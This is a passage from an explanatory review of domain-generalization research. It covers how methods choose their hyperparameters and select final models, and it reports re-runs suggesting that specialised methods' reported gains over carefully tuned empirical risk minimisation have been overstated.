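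Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat empirical risk minimisation by more than one point on average, whichever data they used to choose settings. They trained this baseline carefully. For photographs, they used a larger network than most earlier work and augmented the images with crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. They describe augmentation as feature removal, so the baseline already had some of the invariances that the other methods were supposed to learn. They did not augment the coloured digits, because changing the colours would have supplied the very invariance being tested.

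Their result is weaker evidence about shortcuts than about changes of environment in general, because only one of the seven data sets, the coloured digits, was built so that the relation between image and label changes with the environment. The others mostly test whether a network can recognise objects in a new style, place or camera view.

They recommend that every method specify how to choose its settings. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tests one compromise, which is to reserve a separate environment for choosing them. In some of its experiments, the spurious correlation in that environment is stronger than in one of the training and test environments and weaker than in the other. This avoids using the test environment to choose settings but requires knowing which correlation is likely to change.

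### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still differ in how they choose settings. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) calls carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation a robust baseline. It reports top results for its own method on real photographs, but the settings were chosen using data from the test environment. It finds no significant improvement on synthetic data.

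Methods that train without subgroup labels may still need them to select a final model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's final model by worst-subgroup accuracy. This makes the comparison fair, but a practitioner without subgroup labels could not select a model this way.

*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) includes new runs of older methods. On TerraIncognita, a collection of camera-trap photographs, empirical risk minimisation scored 49.0%, compared with 46.1% in an earlier benchmark. IB-ERM, a variant with an information bottleneck, scored 50.3%, well below the 56.4% originally reported. These runs support the older warning that reported results can understate the baseline's accuracy and overstate that of specialised methods.

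*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports large gains when training can include unlabelled images from the test environment. Its own method improved on empirical risk minimisation by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on coloured digits. Most of the existing methods it tested still generalised poorly, and some did worse than empirical risk minimisation. These results don't contradict Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who tested methods trained without any data from the test environment.

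*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares rules for choosing when to stop training, using 540 training runs with 51 saved versions of the network in each. The experimenters developed part of their rule on PACS and kept that part fixed for two other data sets. However, they had not decided how to combine the measurements before seeing those results, so they describe some comparisons as exploratory.

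These results don't establish how the methods compare on large pre-trained models. The new runs of empirical risk minimisation used ResNet-50, which was already standard in 2020, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* used ResNet-50 and a small version of BERT. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer, and they warn that a model with many more trainable weights may satisfy the invariance penalty without generalising better.
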